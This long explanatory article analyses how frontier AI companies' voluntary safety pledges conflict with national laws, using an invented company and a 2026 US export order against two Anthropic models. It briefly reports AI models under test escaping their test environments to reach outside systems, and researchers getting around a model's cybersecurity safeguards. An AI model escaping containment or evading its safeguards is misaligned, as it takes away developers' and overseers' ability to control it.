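# When Global AI Safety Pledges Conflict with National Law

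## What AI companies have pledged and which laws can stand in the way

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what current AI can do. Since 2023, the companies that build them have made a series of public promises about severe risks, such as the use of a model in a biological attack or a large cyberattack. They have promised to test their models for these risks, let outsiders test them too, share reports of problems and publish safety information. A voluntary public promise like these is a safety pledge, and a company that has made one is a signatory.

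Every signatory also has a home state, the country whose law governs it most directly, usually because the company has its legal seat and its models there. Home states have laws about what may leave the country and what may become public, and some of these laws restrict acts that the companies have pledged. For example, a company may need a licence before it can give a foreign laboratory access to an unreleased model, and the government may grant that licence late or not at all.

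The pledges contain exceptions, and many of the laws contain licences and exemptions, so reading both texts closely resolves many apparent conflicts. That makes close reading a better starting point than the rule that the law prevails because it is binding and a pledge is not, although companies often end up following that rule.

### The Seoul commitments

The pledge with the widest international membership is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations initially signed. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China.

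The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official web page, records an addition to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the new signatories were Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. They brought the total to twenty, of which eleven are American and three Chinese. Fourteen signatories are therefore based in the two countries whose export and secrecy laws matter most to frontier AI.

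AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has an opening passage and eight numbered paragraphs, and its promises differ a good deal in strength.

In the firmest pledge, each signatory agreed to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework that explains how it manages severe risks. Paragraphs I to V set out the contents. The company assesses risks across a model's life, including before deployment. It sets thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and describes the measures that will keep risks below them. If no measure can keep a risk below its threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies are to set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and the thresholds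 should fit international agreements to which those governments are party.

A promise to withhold a model rarely conflicts with the law, because few laws require a company to release a product. Conflicts come from promises to hand something over, and the Seoul wording on those is much looser.

The pledge mentions outside evaluation in two places. In the opening passage, the signatories affirm a list of current best practices that includes "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Paragraph I adds that risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". It lists the evaluators as independent third parties, home governments, and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Neither passage gives any particular tester a right of access, or sets a level of access or a date. An American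 company that could not lawfully open a model to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, could therefore still keep this part of the pledge by hiring American red-teamers.

Signatories promise even less on information sharing. They will "work toward" it, but the Seoul text does not specify with whom or about what. They also commit to encouraging third parties to find and report vulnerabilities, which covers only reports that companies receive. Nothing in the text obliges a company to notify a foreign government of an incident.

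Paragraph VIII commits companies only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks and in checking whether a company follows its framework. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A companion page, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These include all three Chinese signatories, but also a French, an American and an Emirati organisation. The list does not include reasons, so the missed deadline is weak evidence that Chinese law, or any other law, stood in the way.

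### The transparency clause and its exceptions

Paragraph VII matters most for conflicting duties. Signatories promise public transparency about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, "except insofar as" openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Where appropriate, companies are still to give trusted actors, such as their home governments or an appointed body, the fuller details that "cannot be shared publicly".

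There are two exceptions, one for risk and one for commercial secrets. The words "insofar as" limit each exception to the information that would do the damage, so a company that cannot safely publish the details of a test of biological knowledge has still pledged to publish the rest of its report. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* overstated the exceptions when it said that companies need not provide any information where one applies.

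The grammar leaves unclear whether "to a degree disproportionate" applies to both exceptions or only the commercial one. If it applies to both, a company must weigh any added risk against the public benefit of disclosure. Otherwise, even a slight increase in risk justifies withholding information. The first reading is more natural, since "increase risk to a degree disproportionate" makes ordinary sense, and it leaves companies with some obligation to disclose.

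Paragraph VII has no exception for legal prohibition, such as the phrase "subject to applicable law" that often appears in contracts and corporate policies. If a secrecy order prevents a company from publishing, the company must therefore either rely on one of the paragraph's two exceptions or accept that it is departing from the pledge. Relying on an exception is easy when the government imposed secrecy because publication would be dangerous, but harder when the law protects something else, such as a trade advantage or the state's reputation.

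The second sentence offers some relief. It covers information that "cannot be shared publicly" without limiting the reasons, so it arguably includes material that the law bars from publication. It also names the home government as a recipient, and that is usually the one a company may lawfully tell. A signatory under a secrecy order can therefore keep part of the promise by briefing its own authorities, but this does not inform anyone abroad. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, treats the fuller disclosure to trusted actors as a counterweight to the exceptions. That is true for the home government, but a foreign government gets the fuller account only if the company counts it among its trusted actors.

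The text defines "home governments" as the governments of the countries where organisations have their headquarters. For most signatories, that country is also the home state as defined above, but a company's headquarters and models can be in different places. In 2023, a subsidiary of G42, a company with headquarters in Abu Dhabi, trained its Arabic language model Jais on a supercomputer in California. The home government for the pledge was the Emirati one, but American export law applied to technology on American soil. A lawyer who assumes that the home government is the one whose law can stop the company may therefore look at the wrong country.

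The signatories also say that their approaches "may evolve" and that they will explain any changes, with reasons, in public updates. A company that meets a legal obstacle can therefore change its practice openly without breaking the pledge. However, it may be unable to give its reasons, because some secrecy orders forbid a company to mention that the order exists.

### What other pledges add

The G7 countries had already issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. One of its eleven actions covers sharing information and reporting incidents among companies, governments, civil society and academia, so the code is more explicit about incidents than the Seoul text. It also states that jurisdictions may carry out the actions in different ways, which gives a company some room to argue that national law affects what it has to do under the code. In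 February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company leaves something out.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found them strikingly similar to the Seoul text despite their domestic branding. Both include promises to red-team for severe threats, be transparent about what models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for security. The Chinese commitments matter here mainly because they cover companies that did not sign the Seoul text. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, is among these, and without the Chinese commitments it would have no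 comparable pledge for Chinese law to obstruct.

Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it lets companies show that they comply with duties the EU AI Act imposes whether or not they sign. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. It calls for a safety framework, a report on each model, outside evaluation in many cases, and notice of serious incidents within two days for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen days for some other harms. Companies send their reports to the EU AI Office, which enforces the Act's duties. Waiting three months for a licence is only an inconvenience under the Seoul text, but when a company has two days to report, the wait has the same effect as a refusal.

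The next summit pledge moved away from severe risk. On 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a group of companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The big picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere alongside the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two commitments, which are to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use the companies' systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts.

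TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan that dangers such as loss of control were discussed in the corridors but left out of the official outcome. Even so, the New Delhi promises raise legal issues that the Seoul text mostly avoids. Usage findings come from records of what people in many countries typed, and some of those countries restrict the export of such records. Testing in a new language means writing prompts about topics that are sensitive where people speak that language.

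At the same summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to TIME. Seven months later the White House sponsored its own pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

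webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the document. Each company will maintain four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in training and in use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
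3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor is a notable addition, since the Seoul text doesn't require an independent check of the controls themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected the passage on hacking with recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

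The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no announced enforcement mechanism. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

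A company can keep the American accord without sending anything abroad, because the auditor may be American and the required reports go to the company's own board. The accord is consistent with the Seoul commitments, but it gives the six companies a domestic pledge to fall back on when American law makes the international one hard to keep.

### Four kinds of law that can obstruct a pledge

National security and secrecy laws forbid companies to disclose information that the state considers sensitive, even if they produced it themselves. Twitter sued the US government in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures on the national-security requests it had received, and finally lost in 2024. Chinese secrecy rules kept American regulators from seeing Chinese auditors' files for more than a decade, until an agreement in 2022. Chinese authorities also punished Alibaba Cloud in 2021, after its staff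 reported a flaw in the Log4j software to the American foundation that maintains it and did not promptly tell them.

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or foreign persons. They can apply even when nothing crosses a border. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export", and in the 1990s they treated posting encryption source code online as an export. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the rules on sharing information about newly found software flaws across borders.

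Content rules forbid people to make, hold or publish certain text or images. Google closed its censored search service in mainland China in 2010 because it would no longer filter results as the rules required. Such rules can also restrict safety testing. British criminal law prohibited people from creating child abuse images, even to test whether a model could produce them, and in November 2025 the government proposed an exemption for authorised testers.

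Data localization laws require certain data to stay in the country or require official approval before it leaves. China, for example, required its auditors' working papers to remain on Chinese territory.

The table pairs these laws with the duties that companies have pledged. "Collision" marks a case in which the law obstructed work on AI models, and "precedent" marks a case from another field. "Possible" means that the law could interfere with the duty, but no case is cited here. The precedents call for some caution because in several of them the company faced a foreign legal demand or a commercial choice. A company can also depart from a voluntary pledge more easily than from a regulator's order.

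| Pledged duty | National security and secrecy law | Export controls | Content rules | Data localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let outsiders test models | Precedent: US inspections of Chinese auditors, until 2022 | Collision: United States, June 2026 | Collision: UK law on child abuse images, 2025 | Precedent: Chinese audit papers |
| Share word of incidents and vulnerabilities | Precedent: Alibaba Cloud, 2021 | Precedent: Hewlett-Packard, 2015 | Possible | Possible |
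| Publish safety information | Precedent: Twitter, 2014–2024 | Precedent: encryption code, 1990s | Precedent: Google in China, 2010 | Possible |
| Give governments confidential detail | Precedent: US demands for Chinese audit files | Possible | Possible | Precedent: Chinese audit papers |

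## How to tell whether a pledge and a law really conflict

A company may say that the law kept it from honouring a safety pledge. It may be right, or it may have read the pledge or the law too broadly. Four questions, asked in order, help to tell:

1. What exactly does the pledge require, and does one of its exceptions already cover the case?
2. Does the law prohibit the act, require a licence for it or delay it, or has the government merely expressed a wish?
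3. Can the company satisfy both, for instance by redacting a document, choosing another recipient or acting at a later date?
4. If not, what does a breach cost on each side?

If the answer to the third question is no, the conflict is real, and the company cannot meet both duties. The fourth question is the hardest to answer honestly because the company is judging its own excuse, but many cases never reach it.

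The questions draw on court decisions about conflicting national laws and on guidance about business and human rights. Neither deals with voluntary AI pledges, so both need some adjustment.

### What the pledge requires

The first step is to check which models the pledge covers. The Seoul commitments, as archived by AGORA, apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". So if a signatory cannot get permission to show foreign testers a small or outdated model, it probably never promised to show them that model.

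The commitments that American companies made at the White House in 2023 were narrower still. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the first seven signatories limited them to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time and intended to follow them only until regulations on the same issues came into force. A lawyer relying on those commitments today would first have to decide whether newer state laws have already ended them.

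A pledge's wording matters as much as its scope. The Seoul text's loose wording and exceptions will often settle whether it conflicts with a law. However, most signatories have since published their own safety frameworks, which may specify a tester, a date or a recipient where the Seoul text does not. The lawyer should read the framework, and any private agreement with a testing body, alongside the pledge.

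### What the law does

Companies can say they were "not allowed" to act whether they faced a prohibition, a licence requirement, a delay or a request from an official. Only a prohibition fully justifies that claim. If the law requires a licence, a company can't blame the law until it has applied and the government has refused or failed to answer in time. A delay matters only if the pledge has a deadline.

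A request leaves the company free to keep its pledge, so a company that goes along with the request has chosen to depart from the pledge. That may be a sensible choice, particularly if the government making the request also grants the company's licences and buys its models. Such pressure doesn't turn the request into a prohibition, but it is a factor to weigh in the fourth step.

In *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards*, Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale interviewed in-house lawyers and other company representatives about local laws that contradict human rights standards. Following guidance from the UN human rights office, they distinguish laws that require a company to violate a standard from laws that merely allow it to. In the second case, the company should keep to the standard. The same reasoning applies to safety pledges. If the law neither requires nor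 forbids a company to publish its test results, the company is free to publish them, so a pledge to do so doesn't conflict with the law.

Companies should also be careful about accepting a government's account of its own law. In the Vitamin C litigation, Chinese exporters accused of price-fixing in the United States argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices. The Chinese government supported them with an official statement, which a federal appeals court accepted. The New York Law Journal noted that the Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2018 because the appeals court had deferred too heavily to the statement. If an official tells an AI company that the law forbids a disclosure, the company should treat this as strong but not conclusive evidence, ask which provision the official means, and check that the provision covers the disclosure.

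Sometimes the government's view is only a proposal. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, published a draft policy statement on AI companies that steer their models' outputs away from what consumers expect. According to the law firm Steptoe, the agency's theory is that such steering may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state AI law. Another law firm, Reed Smith, stressed that the statement was not final, and while it remains a draft, the apparent conflict between state and federal law fails at the second step. It would also fail at the third if ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, is right that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

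### Whether the company can satisfy both

American courts define a true conflict narrowly, following the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused insurance companies of conspiring to restrict the cover available in the United States. Some defendants were London reinsurers, which sell insurance to other insurers. They argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain and that American courts should decline the case out of comity, the practice by which courts weigh another state's law and interests. Five of the nine justices rejected this argument. They found no true conflict because the reinsurers did not claim that British law required what American law prohibited, or that obeying both laws was otherwise impossible.

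Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, would have weighed the two countries' interests and dismissed the claims. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, written by a former Supreme Court clerk who worked on the case, the Court called case-by-case weighing "too complex to prove workable" in a 2004 antitrust case, and Scalia himself later turned against it. Some lower courts still weigh interests, but only after finding a true conflict.

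Under the majority's definition, expense and official disapproval do not create a conflict, which rules out many claimed conflicts between safety pledges and the law. Suppose a company has promised outside testing before release and is waiting for an export licence so that a foreign tester can start. It can hire a domestic tester or postpone the release. Postponing may be very expensive, but it satisfies both the pledge and the licensing rule. True conflicts are more likely when the company does not control the timing, for example when an incident starts a reporting deadline.

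*Hartford Fire* fits voluntary pledges badly in one respect, because the justices compared two bodies of law and a pledge is not law. Read literally, the decision would imply that a pledge and a statute can never truly conflict, since a company can always obey the statute and break the pledge without acting unlawfully. Its test is still useful for checking whether one course of action would satisfy both duties, but its legal consequences do not carry over to pledges.

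Guidance on business and human rights is a closer comparison in this respect, since it concerns standards that do not bind companies directly. Under Principle 23 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should comply with all applicable laws and "seek ways to honour" human rights principles when requirements conflict. Under the official commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, a company that cannot fully meet its responsibility should go as far as it can in the circumstances and be able to demonstrate its efforts.

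The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies, have a similar rule. In the wording OECD Watch quotes, companies should honour the Guidelines' standards "to the fullest extent" that does not make them violate domestic law.

Both rules make compliance a matter of degree. A company that can't publish a whole report should publish the parts it can, and a company that can't send test results abroad this month should send them once it has permission. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules for frontier AI, reports that public disclosures of safety protocols are often redacted. Smit and colleagues also recommend that companies read a conflicting law narrowly. Given the commentary's point about demonstrating efforts, a company should keep its licence applications, its requests for permission and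 the answers.

These rules also fit AI pledges imperfectly. Principle 23 concerns human rights that states have accepted in treaties, and as Smit and colleagues point out, a state may not use its own law to excuse its failure to perform a treaty. The Seoul commitments are not part of a treaty, so a signatory can't use them to argue that its home state breaches an international obligation by blocking a safety test.

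Much of the guidance also concerns companies that face bad laws abroad. Norway, for example, encourages its companies to contact a Norwegian mission or the foreign ministry if a host country's demands, such as a request for secrecy, seem to conflict with international guidelines. An AI company whose own government has ordered secrecy has no equivalent office to contact. Few governments offer as much guidance as Norway. Of the nineteen countries' business and human rights plans in Global NAPs' archived survey, only Belgium's and Norway's contain anything on Principle 23.

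The OECD rule settles the hardest cases in advance, because the standard gives way whenever following it would break domestic law. That helps a company decide what to do, but it doesn't help the foreign government that goes without the information. There are also few cases to learn from. When Smit and colleagues did their research, complainants had invoked the rule in four cases before the national bodies that hear complaints under the Guidelines. Each time, the body treated enforcing local law as a matter for the local authorities.

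### What a breach costs on each side

For true conflicts, American courts have a list of factors from *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987). After a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa, the plaintiffs asked the manufacturers, which the French state owned, for documents in France. A French blocking statute, a law against complying with certain foreign demands, stood in the way. The manufacturers wanted the plaintiffs to go first through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to make that a general rule. It also held that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order a company to produce evidence. Courts should instead examine each case, and the justices listed five relevant factors:

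- how important the information is to the litigation;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to obtain it;
- how far a refusal would undermine important American interests, or compliance would undermine those of the country where the information is.

Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented in part, predicted that lower courts would do this analysis badly because the majority had given them so little guidance.

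In English courts, a party that resists a court order because obeying it would break foreign law must first show a real risk of prosecution abroad, according to Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2024), a barristers' newsletter. A technical breach of the foreign law or a lesser sanction is not enough. If the risk is real, the court weighs it against the importance of the order, and it can word the order to reduce the risk.

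American law has a related doctrine, foreign state compulsion, which can excuse a violation of US law that foreign law compelled. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, a party relying on the doctrine must show that severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law were likely and that the party tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

None of these tests transfers directly to a pledge, because in each a judge weighs one state's law against another's. No court will order a company to keep the Seoul commitments as such, and a company that applies the factors itself will be tempted to decide in its own favour. The factors are still useful as a checklist. A foreign government's request for a specific test result that it can't get elsewhere should count for more than a general request for openness. Following the English test, the company should also consider how likely it is to be penalised,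 since many laws carry penalties that prosecutors rarely seek.

A company that faces a severe penalty for disobeying the law will almost always break a pledge instead, unless breaking the pledge is also unlawful. Smit and colleagues describe a communications company that received a government order to shut down its network. Its lawyers advised it to comply because the penalty for refusing was imprisonment, suspension of its operating licence, or both.

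### How a pledge can gain legal force

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business conduct in the United States. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary on the White House commitments of July 2023, argued that the FTC can use Section 5 against a company that breaks a public safety promise. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. State consumer protection laws give the states almost identical powers.

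The argument is sound but limited. Its precedents come from privacy and advertising, and most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. Deception also requires a material statement that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A promise to test a model for dangerous behaviour could meet that standard, because customers may rely on it. It would be much harder to show that consumers choose a chatbot because a British laboratory examined it first.

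California has created a more direct route through *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to the National Law Review, the state's attorney general enforces the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

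The firmest of the Seoul commitments was to publish a framework, and California law now binds a company to the framework it publishes, although the commitments themselves have not become law there. A company that writes into its framework that a particular foreign body will test every model has made that testing a legal duty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar legislation in New York and Illinois.

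SB 53 also has an exception that the Seoul text lacks. A company may redact what it publishes where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with "any federal or state law". The list doesn't include foreign law, so a company that wants to leave something out because of a Chinese or British secrecy rule would have to justify the omission on another ground, such as public safety.

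The redaction clause covers only documents, so it doesn't excuse a company that doesn't run a test its framework promises. If federal law forbids the test, federal law prevails over California's, but changing the framework is safer. The company must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

SB 53, California's AI law, leaves gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the 2026 escapes from test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law. OpenAI disclosed its incident though it had no legal duty to.

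The European Union links its voluntary code more closely to binding law. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable models can rely on the code to show compliance until formal European standards replace it. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When American law blocks a report that a company owes under the Act, the conflict is between two laws. The doctrines from *Hartford Fire* and *Aérospatiale* are then much better analogies, although European authorities don't have to follow them.

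A pledge may also have legal effect through English negligence law. Smit and colleagues cite *Vilca v Xstrata* (2016), in which an English court indicated that a company's commitment to a voluntary code on security and human rights could help to show that it owed a duty of care. Someone harmed by an AI model might make the same argument about a safety pledge.

### Whether companies can breach such vague pledges

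A sceptic could object that a company can hardly breach a promise to do something "as appropriate", and that a promise it can't breach can't conflict with a law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, partly supports this objection. It rates voluntary commitments, including Seoul's, as failing on four of six dimensions and strained on the other two. Companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to do the same.

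Even a framework with legal backing can be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that the model's high cybersecurity risk should have triggered special safeguards under OpenAI's framework, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* attributes this kind of weakness to politics, because legislators could get bills passed only by building on what the industry already did.

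The Seoul promises on information sharing and outside evaluation are too vague to conflict clearly with a law. A company that shares very little has not clearly broken them, so a law that stops it from sharing more does not clearly conflict with them. A breach of the promise to publish a framework is easier to identify because that promise had a deadline, which at least six signatories missed. Vague language may protect companies less than they expect in a deception case. Kelley Drye notes that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, including what it implies.

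If a company says its pledge was too vague to commit it to anything definite, it can't also say that the law prevented it from keeping that pledge.

### One company and four duties

Alder is an invented company with its headquarters and models in California. It has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and it is large enough for SB 53's framework rules to apply. In its framework, Alder promises that independent outside testers will assess every frontier model before release.

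Alder plans to have UK AISI test its next model. An official at the US Commerce Department calls and asks the company to keep foreign testers away. The request is not legally binding, so Alder can go ahead. A week later, the department writes that Alder needs a licence to give the British testers access. This is a legal obstacle, but neither the Seoul text nor Alder's framework names UK AISI, so using an American tester would satisfy both the pledge and the law. Even if Alder had promised access to UK AISI by name, it could wait for the licence and release the model later. If the government refused the licence, Alder could keep that promise only by not releasing the model. The pledge and the law do not truly conflict, although British officials may learn less about the model than they had hoped.

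**Publication.** The model's safety report includes results from tests of biological knowledge, and a federal order forbids Alder to publish some of them. Again there is no true conflict, because the Seoul exception for increased risk probably covers these results and SB 53 permits the redaction. Alder publishes the rest. Under SB 53 it must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the full version for five years. It must also avoid claiming that the published report is complete.

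**Incident reporting.** After the release, attackers use the model to shut down part of a European power grid. Under the EU code, Alder has two days to notify the EU AI Office. At the request of investigators, an American court orders Alder not to disclose anything about the incident for thirty days, including that it happened. The Seoul commitments do not conflict with the order because they contain no duty to notify a foreign government. The EU duty is in true conflict with it, since Alder can't send any notice within two days without defying the court.

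In the fourth step, Alder compares a possible European fine with punishment for contempt of court, which can include prison for its executives. It will probably obey the order. It should also ask the court at once to narrow the order or to let the US government notify the EU AI Office, and keep a record of these requests. If the order covered only technical details, Alder could avoid the conflict by sending a short notice on time and adding the details later.

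**Confidential detail for a regulator.** The EU AI Office then uses its powers under the AI Act to demand the full results of Alder's cybersecurity tests within a month. The Commerce Department grants a licence for most of the file but refuses one for a section that contains working attack methods. Alder can send everything else on time, so the conflict covers only that section. Alder can offer a summary that leaves out the methods, and if the EU AI Office accepts it, Alder has satisfied both governments.

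If the office insists on the full section, the conflict is real. Alder can then argue from the *Aérospatiale* factors, though they don't bind the office. The demand is specific and the information is important, which both favour disclosure. But the office may be able to learn the same thing by testing the model through hosted access, with the model kept on Alder's servers. Alder has a fairly strong case for withholding the attack methods if American law permits that access. If it doesn't, the office has no other way to get the information, and Alder must choose which law to break.

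## Model access for foreign testers under US export controls

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic much the same order as the invented company Alder received. The order required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's new models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The department withdrew the order after eighteen days, before any court had decided whether it was lawful. Companies therefore still don't know for certain whether a foreign tester who uses a model over the internet is receiving an export.

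### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

The case involves three models with similar names. Anthropic released the first, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company limited the model to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, after it had identified thousands of software vulnerabilities.

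The order concerned the other two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Some commentary confuses these models with the Preview. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), for example, calls the April model Mythos 5.

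Outsiders tested Fable 5 before its release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic listed the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations among those who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. By the time the order arrived, the company had done the kind of outside evaluation that the Seoul commitments describe.

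The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models to "any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included Anthropic's own foreign employees. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), adds that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users.

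Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including competitors', could produce the same results. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a very different account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who considered the flaw grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

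In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before Congress. He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), and that such assessments were the job of its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if the department thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model with these abilities.

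On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. A second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 US institutions. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained an additional filter against the reported technique. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the letter said a licence was "no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only to US organisations, while Anthropic continued to discuss its foreign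 partners with the government. The licence requirement therefore does not explain why those partners were still waiting after 30 June.

### Who lost access and who kept it

Some organizations kept access to Mythos Preview after the shutdown. Constantin reported that two American companies, the industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, still had it a week after the order. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

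In its two June announcements, Anthropic did not say what happened to UK AISI's access. Any access the institute still had to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 very probably ended on the evening of 12 June, because Anthropic disabled both models for all users and the licence requirement applied to every destination. The exemption of 26 June would not have helped, since it covered US organisations. The institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order may have disrupted little of its work on that model. If the order had arrived a month earlier, it could have stopped that work before release.

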